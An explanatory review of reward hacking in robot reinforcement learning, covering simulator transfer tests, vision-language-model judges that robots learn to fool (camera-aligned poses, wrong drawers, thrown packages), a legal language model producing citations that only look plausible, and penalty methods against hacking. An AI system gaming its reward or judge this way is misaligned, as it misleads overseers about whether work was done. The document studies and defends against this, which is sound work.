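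A more basic problem is that distance measures difference rather than harm. A policy much better than the trusted one will also choose different actions. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) points out that a small change in actions can also have large consequences. In an insulin-dosing simulation, policies with similar actions left patients with very different glucose levels. This is a reason to compare the states that policies reach rather than their actions. For language models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes later detectors that look for outliers in a model's internal activations.

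Akter and colleagues tested a baseline similar to the trusted-policy method. They trained a policy to imitate expert demonstrations and flagged episodes in which the robot's policy diverged too far from it. Without using the true reward, this baseline achieved a respectable F1 score of 0.705, compared with 0.800 for their six detectors.

Pan and colleagues suggest adding a detector to the training objective to remove unwanted behaviour, but they warn that the policy would then be optimised against it. Wan and colleagues explain that an alarm threshold's error rate no longer applies after such training, because the training changes the runs. Engineers set the threshold on runs with known outcomes, and its error rate holds only while later runs resemble those.

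### Changing the physics

Changing the simulator is a more direct way to expose a policy that depends on the simulator's errors. Singh (2026, not the Singh behind Hungry Thirsty) used this method in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, with a model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The policies learned to walk inside neural networks that predict the robot's next state, and Singh then ran them in MuJoCo, a conventional physics simulator.

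| Simulator used for training | Return during training | Episodes with a fall in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Released by the original developers | 2.07 | 10% |
| Rebuilt, three versions | 3.79, 3.95 and 5.13 | 100% for each |

Anyone who chose a policy by its training return would have picked one of the three that always fell. The recordings used to rebuild the simulators contained no falls, so the simulators almost never predicted one, and the policies learned movements that worked only in simulation.

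As a control, Singh first tested whether the original developers' finished policy could walk in MuJoCo, and it fell in only 1 of 80 episodes. Without this control, the falls in the later tests could equally have come from a bad MuJoCo model of the robot.

Even so, the held-out measure was faulty. When Singh compared nine versions of the released simulator, the policies from the two most damaged versions ranked third and fourth by return in MuJoCo because they stood still and never fell. Singh then introduced a score for how well a policy follows the commanded speed and direction. Standing still scores 0.069 on it, and the developers' policy scores 0.942.

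A policy can fail in a second simulator for reasons other than reward hacking. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, note that simulators implement physics differently, so settings matched to a real robot in one may not carry over to another. In a comparison in *∇Mimic* (2026), a humanoid policy's score fell from 0.87 to 0.75 when one setting was changed so that the simulator registered collisions between the robot's own body parts. That policy may have relied on limbs passing through each other, or it may never have had to avoid such collisions. By contrast, the final policies from *∇Mimic*'s own method scored almost the same in both of the paper's simulators.

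A lucky training run can also look like a simulator exploit. *PhySA* (2026), a study of rewards for humanoid movement, reports a run that cut joint acceleration by 59.5%. In a second simulator, the reduction was only 2.2%. However, three repeat runs in the original simulator averaged a reduction of 7.2%, which could easily be chance, so most of the gain disappeared even without a change in physics. It makes sense to repeat the training in the same simulator before attributing such a drop to an exploit.

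Physics tests also need conditions that were left out of training. *PolySim* (2025) trains humanoid policies in three simulators at once, then tests them on a real Unitree G1 and in MuJoCo, which they did not train in. If they had also trained in MuJoCo, success there would be much weaker evidence that they don't exploit simulator errors. The same applies to domain randomisation. A robot trained on floors with friction between 0.5 and 1.5 should pass a friction test within that range even if it has learned to exploit some other error.

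Singh also reversed the test by running the developers' trusted policy in 19 related simulators to predict which ones would produce policies that walk. The predicted ranking was good, with a rank correlation of up to 0.84. Ranking the simulators by how accurately they predicted the next few states put them partly backwards. But the test may only have measured how much each simulator differed from the one the trusted policy was trained in, and a team building its first robot may not have such a policy.

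### False alarms and misses

An unusual but good solution can look like hacking. In one of Akter and colleagues' cases, a HalfCheetah began to move backwards early in training, and the detector for unusual actions flagged it. This exploration eventually led to a 12% improvement in energy efficiency. Of 50 false alarms they examined, 42% were useful exploration of this kind, 28% came from noisy rewards and 18% were ordinary poor performance. Of 50 cases of hacking that the detectors missed, 38% were subtle and fell below the alarm threshold, 26% were new kinds of exploit and 22% developed too slowly to trigger the detectors.

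How many alarms are false also depends on how common hacking is. In the expert-labelled episodes, 21.3% were hacking. Together with the published precision and recall, this implies that the detectors flagged about 6.1% of the normal episodes. If that rate and the recall stay the same, 1,000 episodes would give these results:

| Share of episodes with hacking | Hacking episodes caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
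|---|---|---|---|
| 21.3% (all environments) | 174 | 48 | 78% |
| 16.2% (the four simulated bodies) | 132 | 51 | 72% |
| 5% | 41 | 58 | 41% |
| 1% | 8 | 60 | 12% |

At a rate of 1%, seven out of eight alarms are false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts someone to watch a short video, but not if it automatically discards the policy.

Misses matter more in a reward search. In the earlier example, a search through 400 candidates with a 1% exploit rate had a 98% chance of finding at least one exploit. A detector with 81.7% recall would lower the chance that an exploit gets through to about 52%, but would also discard around 24 good candidates. This is a large improvement, but a single surviving exploit is enough for the search to select a bad reward. The calculation also assumes that the detector's misses are random, but it may well miss exploits from the same prompt for the same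 reason.

A detector is likely to miss whatever the proxy misses if both use the same information. Sahoo and Shenk's legal model is an example. They checked whether the citations in its answers had a plausible form, and every case name they extracted after training passed because the check didn't look up whether the cases existed. They also designed a score to expose answers that only looked lawyerly, but it depended almost entirely on length, so it couldn't identify which long answers had substance.

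The force sensor that reads no higher than 50 newtons would cause the same problem in a robot. If the reward penalises force measured by this sensor, a detector using the same readings can't distinguish a 50-newton push from a 500-newton blow, however sophisticated its statistics are. An accelerometer inside the package could, and a camera pointed at the package might. If the engineers then add the accelerometer to the reward, the robot may well become gentler, but they will need some other measurement to check whether it has.

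## Can a vision-language model judge the robot's behaviour?

Video can show whether a robot pushed a package or threw it, but someone has to watch the video. A person can easily do this for the winner of a reward search, but reviewing every candidate in every round is tedious. Several groups now use a vision-language model to review the videos, and some also let it choose the winning reward. The model's score is still a proxy, and a search or a robot can exploit its mistakes.

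### From video to reward code

Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent keeps Eureka's loop but ranks the candidates by GPT-5's assessment of their videos instead of by success rate.

GPT-5 receives the instruction, the simulator's code and a picture of the scene. It splits the instruction into subtasks, about five for a simple task and ten for a long one, and then writes several reward functions. Each is a weighted sum of terms based on the subtasks, plus a large bonus for success. The program trains a policy on each reward function and records three runs of each policy.

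For every run, GPT-5 gets 20 images, gives each subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains the score in words. A candidate's overall score is the plain average over its $K$ runs and $J$ subtasks:

$$\bar{s}_n = \frac{1}{KJ} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{J} s_{n,k,j}$$

The candidate with the highest average wins the round. GPT-5 summarises the winner's recurring failures, rewords one subtask if its wording allowed those failures, and writes new versions of the winning reward to address them. A full search has five rounds, with four candidates per round for tabletop tasks and eight for humanoid tasks. It takes 20 to 40 GPU hours for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid one.

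### Both hands on the package

The simulator's own success check for the package task requires only that the centre of the box come within 10 cm of the target horizontally. The check does not depend on height or speed, and the run ends as soon as the box meets this condition, so a box that flies over the target can pass. The box is easy to throw because it weighs only about 2.6 kg, despite being 80 cm wide.

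In Lee and colleagues' published example, GPT-5 split the instruction into seven subtasks. A trained humanoid then crouched, leaned its upper body against the box and pushed it almost to the target. GPT-5 gave full marks for getting behind the box and for lining it up with the target, and 0.5 for each of the other five subtasks, for an average of 0.64. GPT-5 reported that the hand contact was weak and uneven because the rewards for moving the box outweighed the reward for touching it properly.

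GPT-5 then rewrote the third subtask to ask for both palms flat on the rear face, in continuous contact, and changed the code to match. The new code gives each hand a contact score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the pushing reward by the lower of the two:

$$r_{\text{push}} = \min(c_{\text{left}}, c_{\text{right}}) \cdot \left(1 - e^{-\max(v,\,0)}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the speed of the box towards the target. If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right hand 0.1, the robot gets a tenth of the reward for pushing, whereas averaging the two scores would give it 45%. The reward for getting the box closer to the target has the same condition. A robot that throws the box loses almost all of both rewards once the box is well away from its hands.

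The contact score is itself a proxy, because the code calculates it from the positions of the hands and doesn't measure touch. The score falls as the hands get farther from the centre of the box's rear face. By the published formula, a hand hovering 5 cm behind that point scores about 0.77, while a palm pressed against the box 20 cm to one side scores about 0.36. A robot could therefore score best by holding both hands close to the centre without touching the box. This might be visible in the next round's videos, if the images are clear enough to show a 5 cm gap.

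GPT-5's report also noted that the box never quite reached the target, without explaining why. The published first reward suggests a reason. Delivery pays 8 points and ends the run, while the other terms can pay nearly 1 point at every step. With the discount factor of 0.98 that Lee and colleagues used, a robot with plenty of time left does better by stalling just short of the target if it earns more than 0.16 points per step there. (The report and the code may come from different candidates, since the names of their reward terms don't match.)

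On another task, GPT-5 did identify a problem of this kind. A robot arm that had to plug in a charger held the plug in front of the socket without pushing it in. GPT-5 noted that the reward levelled off near the socket, so the arm had little to gain from the last step. The revised reward included a term that rises steeply over the final centimetre. GPT-5 could work this out partly because its prompt included the reward code and a log of each reward term along with the images.

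### What the results measure

Lee and colleagues compared the system with Eureka and with the benchmarks' own rewards. They used the simulator's check to measure success. To measure alignment, they gave GPT-4.1 five videos of each trained policy and had it rate how well they followed the instruction from 1 to 5, then rescaled the ratings to 0 to 1.

| Source of the reward | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks |
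|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Hand-written, shaped | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Success only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Eureka also used GPT-5 here, with the same instructions and computing budget, so an older language model can't explain why its robot threw the package. The instructions asked for a push, but Eureka's prompts told GPT-5 to maximise success, and the numbers it got back didn't distinguish a push from a throw. On the humanoid tasks, each system came out ahead on the measure closest to the one it had used in its search.

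In the package search, the videos provided information that the success rate did not. The policy reached a success rate of 1.0 by the second round, when its alignment was only 0.30. Alignment then rose to 0.68 over the remaining rounds. A search guided by success alone would not have favoured the later rewards over the second round's.

The averages hide large differences between the four humanoid tasks:

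| Task | Alignment, Reward Design Agent | Alignment, Eureka | Success, Reward Design Agent | Success, Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Deliver the package | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Open a door and go through | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Basketball | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The basketball result casts doubt on the alignment scores. GPT-4.1 gave perfect marks to Reward Design Agent's policy, which never put the ball in the basket. Lee and colleagues mention that rewards for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it. A rating of 5 is reserved for videos in which the robot achieves every goal, so these ratings were wrong unless the simulator's check is broken. Without basketball, the average alignment is 0.60 for Reward Design Agent and 0.46 for Eureka, so the gap shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14. Reward Design Agent still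 has a clear advantage on the package task.

The two systems had the same alignment on six of the 12 tabletop tasks. Plugging in the charger and lifting a peg upright account for more than the whole difference between their averages, but Eureka did clearly better at inserting a peg. The charger policies got perfect alignment with a success rate of 0.67. Success on that task means getting the plug within 5 mm of its final position, which is hard for a model to judge from video.

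Lee and colleagues added the parts to Eureka one at a time to find out which mattered, testing only on the package and charger tasks. Continuing training from the previous round's best policy raised alignment from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding video analysis raised it to 0.82, and splitting the task into subtasks raised it only slightly more, to 0.84. Increasing the number of candidates per round from one to eight raised alignment from 0.46 to 0.84 and success from 0.20 to 1.00.

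These are averages over two tasks and three training seeds. The effect of the video analysis is big enough to take seriously. Success rose from 0.83 to 1.00 with the subtasks, but a single failed policy out of six would produce the same difference. Lee and colleagues chose the charger and package tasks as representative, but both are among the tasks where the full system beat Eureka most clearly.

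### Racing without a fitness score

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* tests a similar idea on a goal that is harder to measure. The team asked for a driver that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The method replaces a fitness score with a comparison of videos.

In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten reward functions. A filter keeps the five with the highest trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how well each reward agrees with earlier judgements. The program trains a driver on each reward, and GPT-4.1 compares the drivers in pairs. It gets up to three minutes of driving from each car, cut into 15-second clips, along with data such as the car's position and speed. It describes matching clips side by side. A language model then reads all the descriptions and picks the better driver, with no ties allowed.

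Five drivers make ten pairs. The program turns the ten results into a ranking by fitting a strength $b$ to each driver, so that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{b_i}{b_i + b_j}$$

A driver with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. A researcher then watches the top driver and writes comments, which go into the prompt for the next round.

The team ran this search ten times. They also ran ten searches without a judge, in which GPT-4o wrote one reward per round and a person commented on it. In another ten, a language model wrote the comments instead of a person. A driver counted as valid if it spent no more time in contact with other cars or off the track than the worst of five versions of GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing program.

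| | Judge and human comments | Human comments only | Judge and automatic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid drivers | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Finished higher than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best driver's average distance to the leading car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

In races of only four laps, with the tested driver starting last of 20, GT Sophy averaged 318 metres from the lead and a human expert averaged 549. Designers and engineers had refined GT Sophy's reward over a long period, so beating it even three times out of ten is impressive.

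The human comments made a bigger difference than the judge. The gap between ten and eight valid drivers could easily be chance, but the gap between ten and three almost certainly isn't. Without a person, the search tended to produce drivers that hit other cars or left the track too often. The automatic comments were at a disadvantage, though, because the prompt told the language model to describe the driving without saying whether it was good or bad. The next round therefore got a description where a person would have supplied criticism.

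The filter probably contributed little. When the team tested the coefficient, it needed about 100 judgements to predict clearly better than chance which reward would produce the preferred driver. But each search collected only ten judgements per round and 40 in total.

They also found that a reward can correlate almost perfectly with a good one and still train a worse driver. They took the final rewards from two poor searches and adjusted their weights to match the best search's reward as closely as possible. One retrained driver improved, while the other gained places but also had more collisions.

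### How much does the video help?

To check the judge, the Gran Turismo team asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of drivers from video, without knowing which was which.

| Compared with a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Another person | 78.5% |
| Judge with video and driving data | 74.1% |
| Judge with driving data only | 71.5% |
| Judge with video only | 63.0% |

The full judge agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other, compared with 50% for guessing. But it relied mostly on the numerical data. Removing the video lowered its agreement with people by less than 3 percentage points, while removing the data lowered it by 11. If people and judges make errors independently, these figures imply that a person picks the better driver about 88% of the time, the full judge 82% and the video-only judge 67%.

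GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones may well get more from video. Still, Lee and colleagues used the same model for their final alignment ratings and gave it only the instruction and the video. Driving at speed is probably harder to follow than a humanoid pushing a box, so the 67% doesn't carry over directly. But nobody compared the alignment ratings with human ratings, and the basketball result shows they can be badly wrong.

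Relying on driving data also has a cost, because the judge can then share blind spots with a reward computed from the same numbers.

### Is the final judge independent?

Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 during the search and a different model, GPT-4.1, for the final ratings to reduce bias. GPT-5 scores each subtask from the reward code, the reward log and 20 images, while GPT-4.1 gives one overall rating from 50 images. Because GPT-4.1 doesn't get the reward log, a policy that GPT-5 scored highly only because its log looked good would lose that advantage in the final rating.

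However, both models come from OpenAI, and they may well misread the same scenes. In the earlier model of a noisy search, the best-scoring of 40 candidates would score 3.06 on average, but its true quality would average only 1.53. A second judge with independent errors would score it 1.53 on average. If the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second judge would score it 2.29 on average, overstating its quality by half as much as the first.

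A model from another company would probably help, but it would still be given the same images. The simulator's success check is more independent because it uses positions instead of images. It revealed the basketball failure, but it would count a thrown package as a success.

In Krafton AI's *Prompt-to-Policy* (2026), a person types a request such as "do a backflip", and language models write a reward and code that tests for the requested behaviour. After training, this code and a vision-language model assess the policy in parallel, and another component combines their assessments. If the policy fails, a further model revises the reward and the training settings. Krafton AI's description of the system gives no results. Using two checks should work well when they make different mistakes, but both may test for the wrong thing if the models misinterpret the request at the start.

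### When the judge's score becomes the reward

So far, the robots have trained on reward code, and the judge has only compared the finished policies. Researchers can also skip the code and train the robot directly on the judge's score.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg. The only reward came from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that judged from video whether the arm had succeeded. This reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The model often reported success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut.

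On a related task, placing a can, the model wrongly reported success for 26% of clips in which the task was unfinished. These errors depend on what the camera shows, which makes them more harmful than random errors would be. With random errors, an arm that always stopped halfway would earn 0.26 per run on average and one that placed the can would earn 1, so training would still favour placing it. But if the model always reports success for a particular pose, an arm that learns this pose earns 1 every time, and the pose may be much easier to learn than the real task.

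The order in which a robot discovers behaviours makes this worse. Suppose that early in training it completes the task in 1% of runs and reaches the misleading pose in 20%. Then 20 out of every 21 rewards are for the pose, so training will mostly reinforce the pose.

Specialised models make such mistakes too. *RoboReward* (2026) examined Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained on robot data. In one video, a robot was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but ended by holding it above the towel. The model gave it 5 out of 5, a reward that teaches the robot to stop early. In another, the robot pulled a drawer open as requested but got 2 out of 5, so a success earned little reward.

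*SOLE-R1* (2026) compares the success a judge reports with the robot's actual success. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward, most failures were reward hacking, with high reported success and low true success. When the paper's own model, built to supply rewards, failed, it was more often because its scores were too flat or noisy to learn from. The robot still can't do the task in that case, but engineers can see the failure from the low score. All the models tended to miss brief events, misjudge objects partly out of view, and give credit for getting close.

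### Looking right from one angle

OpenAI's robot that only appeared to be grasping an object exploited a basic property of images. A camera maps a point at sideways position $X$, height $Y$ and distance $Z$ to the image position

$$(x, y) = \left(\frac{fX}{Z}, \frac{fY}{Z}\right)$$

where $f$ is the focal length. Doubling $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ leaves $x$ and $y$ unchanged, so every point on a line through the camera lands on the same spot. A gripper half a metre in front of an object can appear exactly on top of it, with only its size, its shadow and what it hides to give it away. Simulated arms trained on a vision-language model's score have learned to stop along this line as well.

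A second camera to the side removes the ambiguity, because the gripper and the object can coincide in both views only if they are in nearly the same place. An extra view is easy to add in a simulator. It prevents this exploit but not others, such as a grip that looks firm from every side but isn't.

A robot can also perform the right action on the wrong object. In *CriticHack* (2026), a robot policy that already had some skill at opening drawers was trained further on scores from Robometer, a model that rates robot videos. The policy's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but its rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own success signal raised only the success rate. The problem also appeared with the reward model from *RoboReward* and on a physical robot.

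Training can reinforce opening the wrong drawer even if the judge ranks the right drawer above it. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 for opening the right drawer, 0.6 for the wrong one and 0.1 for opening nothing. A robot that opens each drawer in 20% of attempts and nothing in the other 60% averages 0.36. Training reinforces whatever scores above the average, which at first includes opening the wrong drawer. Once the average passes 0.6, training will start to discourage it, but a short training run may end before then.

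Two common checks would have missed this, because the judge did separate successes from failures and the success rate did go up. *CriticHack* predicts the problem from how the judge scores the policy's existing failures. On a stacking task, it predicted before training which of three object arrangements would lead to trouble. Training then raised the share of wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't raise it in the other two. A correct prediction made before training is better evidence than an explanation found afterwards, although a random guess would have been right one time in three.

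Their repair uses the same idea. The program redraws the video with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, and the judge scores the redrawn video. A wrongly opened drawer now looks closed, so the robot gets no credit for opening it. This removed the increase in wrong-object failures on both tasks and on the physical robot, without human labels. It should work whenever the robot moves the wrong object, but it can't help when the robot mishandles the correct one, such as by throwing it.

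### Fixing the question with demonstrations

Gumbsch and colleagues left the judge as it was and changed the question they asked it. They took three demonstrations of each simulated task and cut each one off at every possible point, which gave them many clips of unfinished attempts and a smaller number of finished ones. A second vision-language model looked at the judge's mistakes on these clips and rewrote the instruction. The program kept the new wording if it scored higher on

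$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR}$$

TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The program tried 100 rewrites in each of ten separate attempts and used the best wording.

Because TPR has such a small weight, accepting one more unfinished clip in a hundred lowers the score as much as rejecting every finished one. A judge that always answers "no" would be useless for training but would score 1.00, which is nearly perfect. The search can get stuck on such a judge, which is partly why it needs several attempts. For the can task, the best wording cut the rate of false successes from 26% to 0, and the judge still recognised 69% of the real ones.

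Some of the new wordings added useful detail, such as the requirement that a mug be fully under the coffee machine. Others were wrong. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because the model identified it as red in some images. These wordings are suited to how one model interprets images of one scene, and Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the method could fail if the lighting or camera changes.

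Robots trained with the rewritten instructions did better on simulated tasks, in some cases almost as well as with the true reward. When a real robot was trained to put a lid on a pot, the rewritten instruction worked about as well as a hand-written success check, and the original instruction did clearly worse. This is good evidence that fewer false successes lead to better policies, though the real-robot result comes from three training runs.

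The 0% figure is limited evidence that the judge is reliable, because it comes from the same clips that the program used to choose the wording. Every clip also came from a demonstration that was on its way to succeeding, so none showed a robot that had found a way to fool the judge. The method removes the judge's mistakes that a robot would encounter on the way to doing the task properly, which seems to have been enough here. A robot with more freedom or a longer training run could still fool the judge with a pose that no demonstration included.

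### Choosing a policy and training one

As with any fitness score, a judge's score is under less optimisation pressure when it is used to choose between finished policies than when policies are trained on it. In Reward Design Agent, a behaviour that fools the judge can be selected only if one of the candidate rewards happens to produce it.

Choosing is subject to this pressure too, because the search also rewrites the reward to fix the faults the judge reports. After several rounds, the remaining faults tend to be ones the judge misses. Averaging over subtasks can also reward the wrong behaviour, even when each score is accurate. On the seven package subtasks, a humanoid that stood, walked, placed its hands and lined itself up correctly, then threw the box onto the target, could fail both pushing subtasks and still average 5/7, or 0.71, which is higher than the 0.64 for the one that leaned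 on the box.

The number of judgements may be the most useful difference in practice. A humanoid search with 40 candidates and three recorded runs of each gives 120 short videos, and an engineer who doubts the judge can watch all of them. Training a single humanoid policy took 10 million steps, in runs of at most 500 steps, so a judge that supplied the reward would have to score at least 20,000 runs.

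## What can be done when the reward is known to be imperfect?

A detector helps only if it detects the failure. Engineers can instead assume from the start that the reward is wrong somewhere and limit the damage. Early stopping is one way to do this. The safety instructions in DrEureka and the human comments in Eureka are less formal ways.

### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the settings she had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward works on her training maps, which have only dirt and grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never thought of and didn't penalise, and drives into it.

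They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment. Rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of grass squares crossed. If $\tilde{w}$ are the weights Alice wrote and $w$ the weights she really wants, then

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi})$$

where $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average feature count of a robot that follows $\tilde{w}$ in the training environment, and $\beta$ is how good Alice is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward:

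$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi})}{Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the prior, the probability of $w$ before anyone sees Alice's reward. $Z(w)$ is the sum of the exponential term over all the rewards she could have written.

Suppose Alice could write a reward that sends the robot along the dirt or one that sends it across the grass, and she writes the dirt reward. If she dislikes grass, the dirt route is worth 3 points more to her. If she doesn't mind grass, the grass route is worth 1 point more because it is shorter. With $\beta = 1$, she would write the dirt reward 95% of the time in the first case and 27% of the time in the second. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, her choice raises the probability that she dislikes grass to 78%.

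Her reward provides no evidence about lava. The training map has none, so the lava count is zero whatever she writes, and the probabilities stay where the prior put them. Suppose a square of lava might truly be worth −10, 0 or 10, with equal probability, and the robot has two routes:

| Route | Lava costs 10 | Lava is harmless | Lava is worth 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | 5 | 15 | 25 | 15 |
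| Around it | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Uncertainty about the reward doesn't protect a robot by itself, because a robot that maximises the average over the possible reward functions still drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot maximise the worst case instead, so it goes around the lava. The robot can take the worst case over a whole route or separately at each step, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also describes both options. Taking it at each step worked better in their tests.

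On grid maps with 5% lava, the cautious robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the reward literally. When two sensors that had agreed in training disagreed about lava, with one reading it as grass and the other as the target, the robot headed for a target on which both agreed. The method still helped when the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings per square and no lava feature. It did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that could identify only dirt, grass and target.

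This caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The method needs a believable prior that includes something close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, adds that updating the prior must be computationally feasible. For a humanoid, each set of weights in the calculation could require its own training run.

A thrown package differs from lava because the throw happens in the training environment. Inverse reward design assumes that the reward works reasonably well there, so it would treat the throw as evidence that people want packages thrown. The same difficulty would arise if the reward came from a reward search. The search selects a reward because its policy got a high fitness score, so inverse reward design would mostly infer which behaviour gets a high fitness score.

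### Staying close to accepted behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* starts from a reference policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward ($r > 0$) over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. A proxy can therefore misrank a pair of policies without counting as hackable, which the definition by Skalse and colleagues doesn't allow.

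It also leads to a guarantee. If $\Delta$ is the improvement over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of each reward under that policy, then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \geq \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure $\eta$ is from the reference policy's. With both scaled to add up to 1,

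$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\eta^{\pi}(s,a)^2}{\eta^{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1$$

If the right side of the guarantee is positive, the true reward must have improved. Training therefore maximises the proxy return minus a penalty of $\sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. The penalty grows as the correlation $r$ weakens.

In the package example, doing nothing has a proxy reward and a true reward of 0, pushing has 8 for both, and throwing has a proxy reward of 10 but a true reward of 2. Suppose the reference policy does nothing in 50% of runs, pushes in 49% and throws in 1%. The correlation between proxy and true rewards is then 0.98, because throws are so rare. After the penalty, always throwing scores 10 − 7.9 = 2.1 and always pushing scores 8 − 0.8 = 7.2. The policy with the highest score after the penalty pushes in about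 95.5% of runs and throws in the rest, for a true reward of 7.7. The reference policy has a true reward of 3.9, and a robot trained on the proxy alone always throws, for a true reward of 2.

A worse reference policy gives much less protection. If the reference policy picks each behaviour a third of the time, the correlation is only 0.54, and the best policy under the penalty throws in 57% of runs. That policy's true reward is 4.6, which is higher than the reference policy's 3.3 but far below the 8 for pushing.

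### Why the choice of distance matters

The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions, but small differences in these probabilities can add up over many steps. If the reference policy has a 1% chance of dropping the package at each step and a new policy has a 2% chance, then after 100 steps the reference policy is still holding the package in 37% of runs and the new one in 13%. For almost any penalty based on action probabilities, *Correlated Proxies* constructs a case in which the penalised score rises while the true reward falls. Occupancy measures include the states a robot reaches, so they reflect the accumulated difference.

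Replacing KL divergence with $\chi^2$ also penalizes rare exploits more heavily. KL grows with the logarithm of how much more often the new policy does something, while $\chi^2$ grows with the ratio itself. Raising the frequency of the once-in-a-billion physics glitch to once in 100 runs gained 10 points at a KL divergence of about 0.15. The square root of $\chi^2$ for the same change is 316, so with the coefficient of 0.8 from the first package example, the penalty would be about 250 points.

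The paper's experiments covered traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and a language model. These are the true rewards for the first four, where higher is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
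| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty prevented reward hacking in all four tasks. It achieved about 85% of the improvement available from the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. In the tomato task it beat training on the true reward, presumably because that training fell short of the optimum. For the language model, the two kinds of distance are the same because a reply counts as a single action, and $\chi^2$ did slightly better than KL.

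For these figures, the researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength in each case, but an engineer wouldn't have the true reward. The guarantee also excludes any state or action that the reference policy never reaches, where $\chi^2$ is infinite. A strict penalty would stop a robot from doing anything the reference policy never does, which could include pushing as well as throwing.

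### Training against the worst plausible reward

The same assumption about correlation supports a more pessimistic approach. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* considers the whole set $\mathcal{C}_r$ of rewards that have correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy. It then looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable one:

$$\max_\pi \min_{R \in \mathcal{C}_r} J_R(\pi)$$

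The inner problem has an exact solution, so training doesn't have to search for the worst reward. In standard deviations above the reference policy, the worst case is

$$r\,p - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}$$

where $p$ is the policy's improvement on the proxy. Subtracting $p^2$ exempts the part of the change in behaviour that follows the proxy directly. In the first package example, the best policy now throws in 2.5% of runs instead of 4.5%, and the true reward rises slightly, to 7.9.

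The experiments used the same five environments, with the occupancy penalty as the main baseline. The worst-case rows are in standard deviations, and the tomato row leaves out states and actions that the reference policy never reached.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, reference policy | −1,004 | −12.0 | −79.7 | 5.96 |
| True reward, occupancy penalty | −666 | −12.8 | −49.7 | 9.10 |
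| True reward, robust training | −750 | −11.0 | −48.2 | 8.24 |
| Worst case, occupancy penalty | −19,600 | −5,310,000 | −27.5 | −1.51 |
| Worst case, robust training | −268 | −63 | −1.7 | −1.37 |

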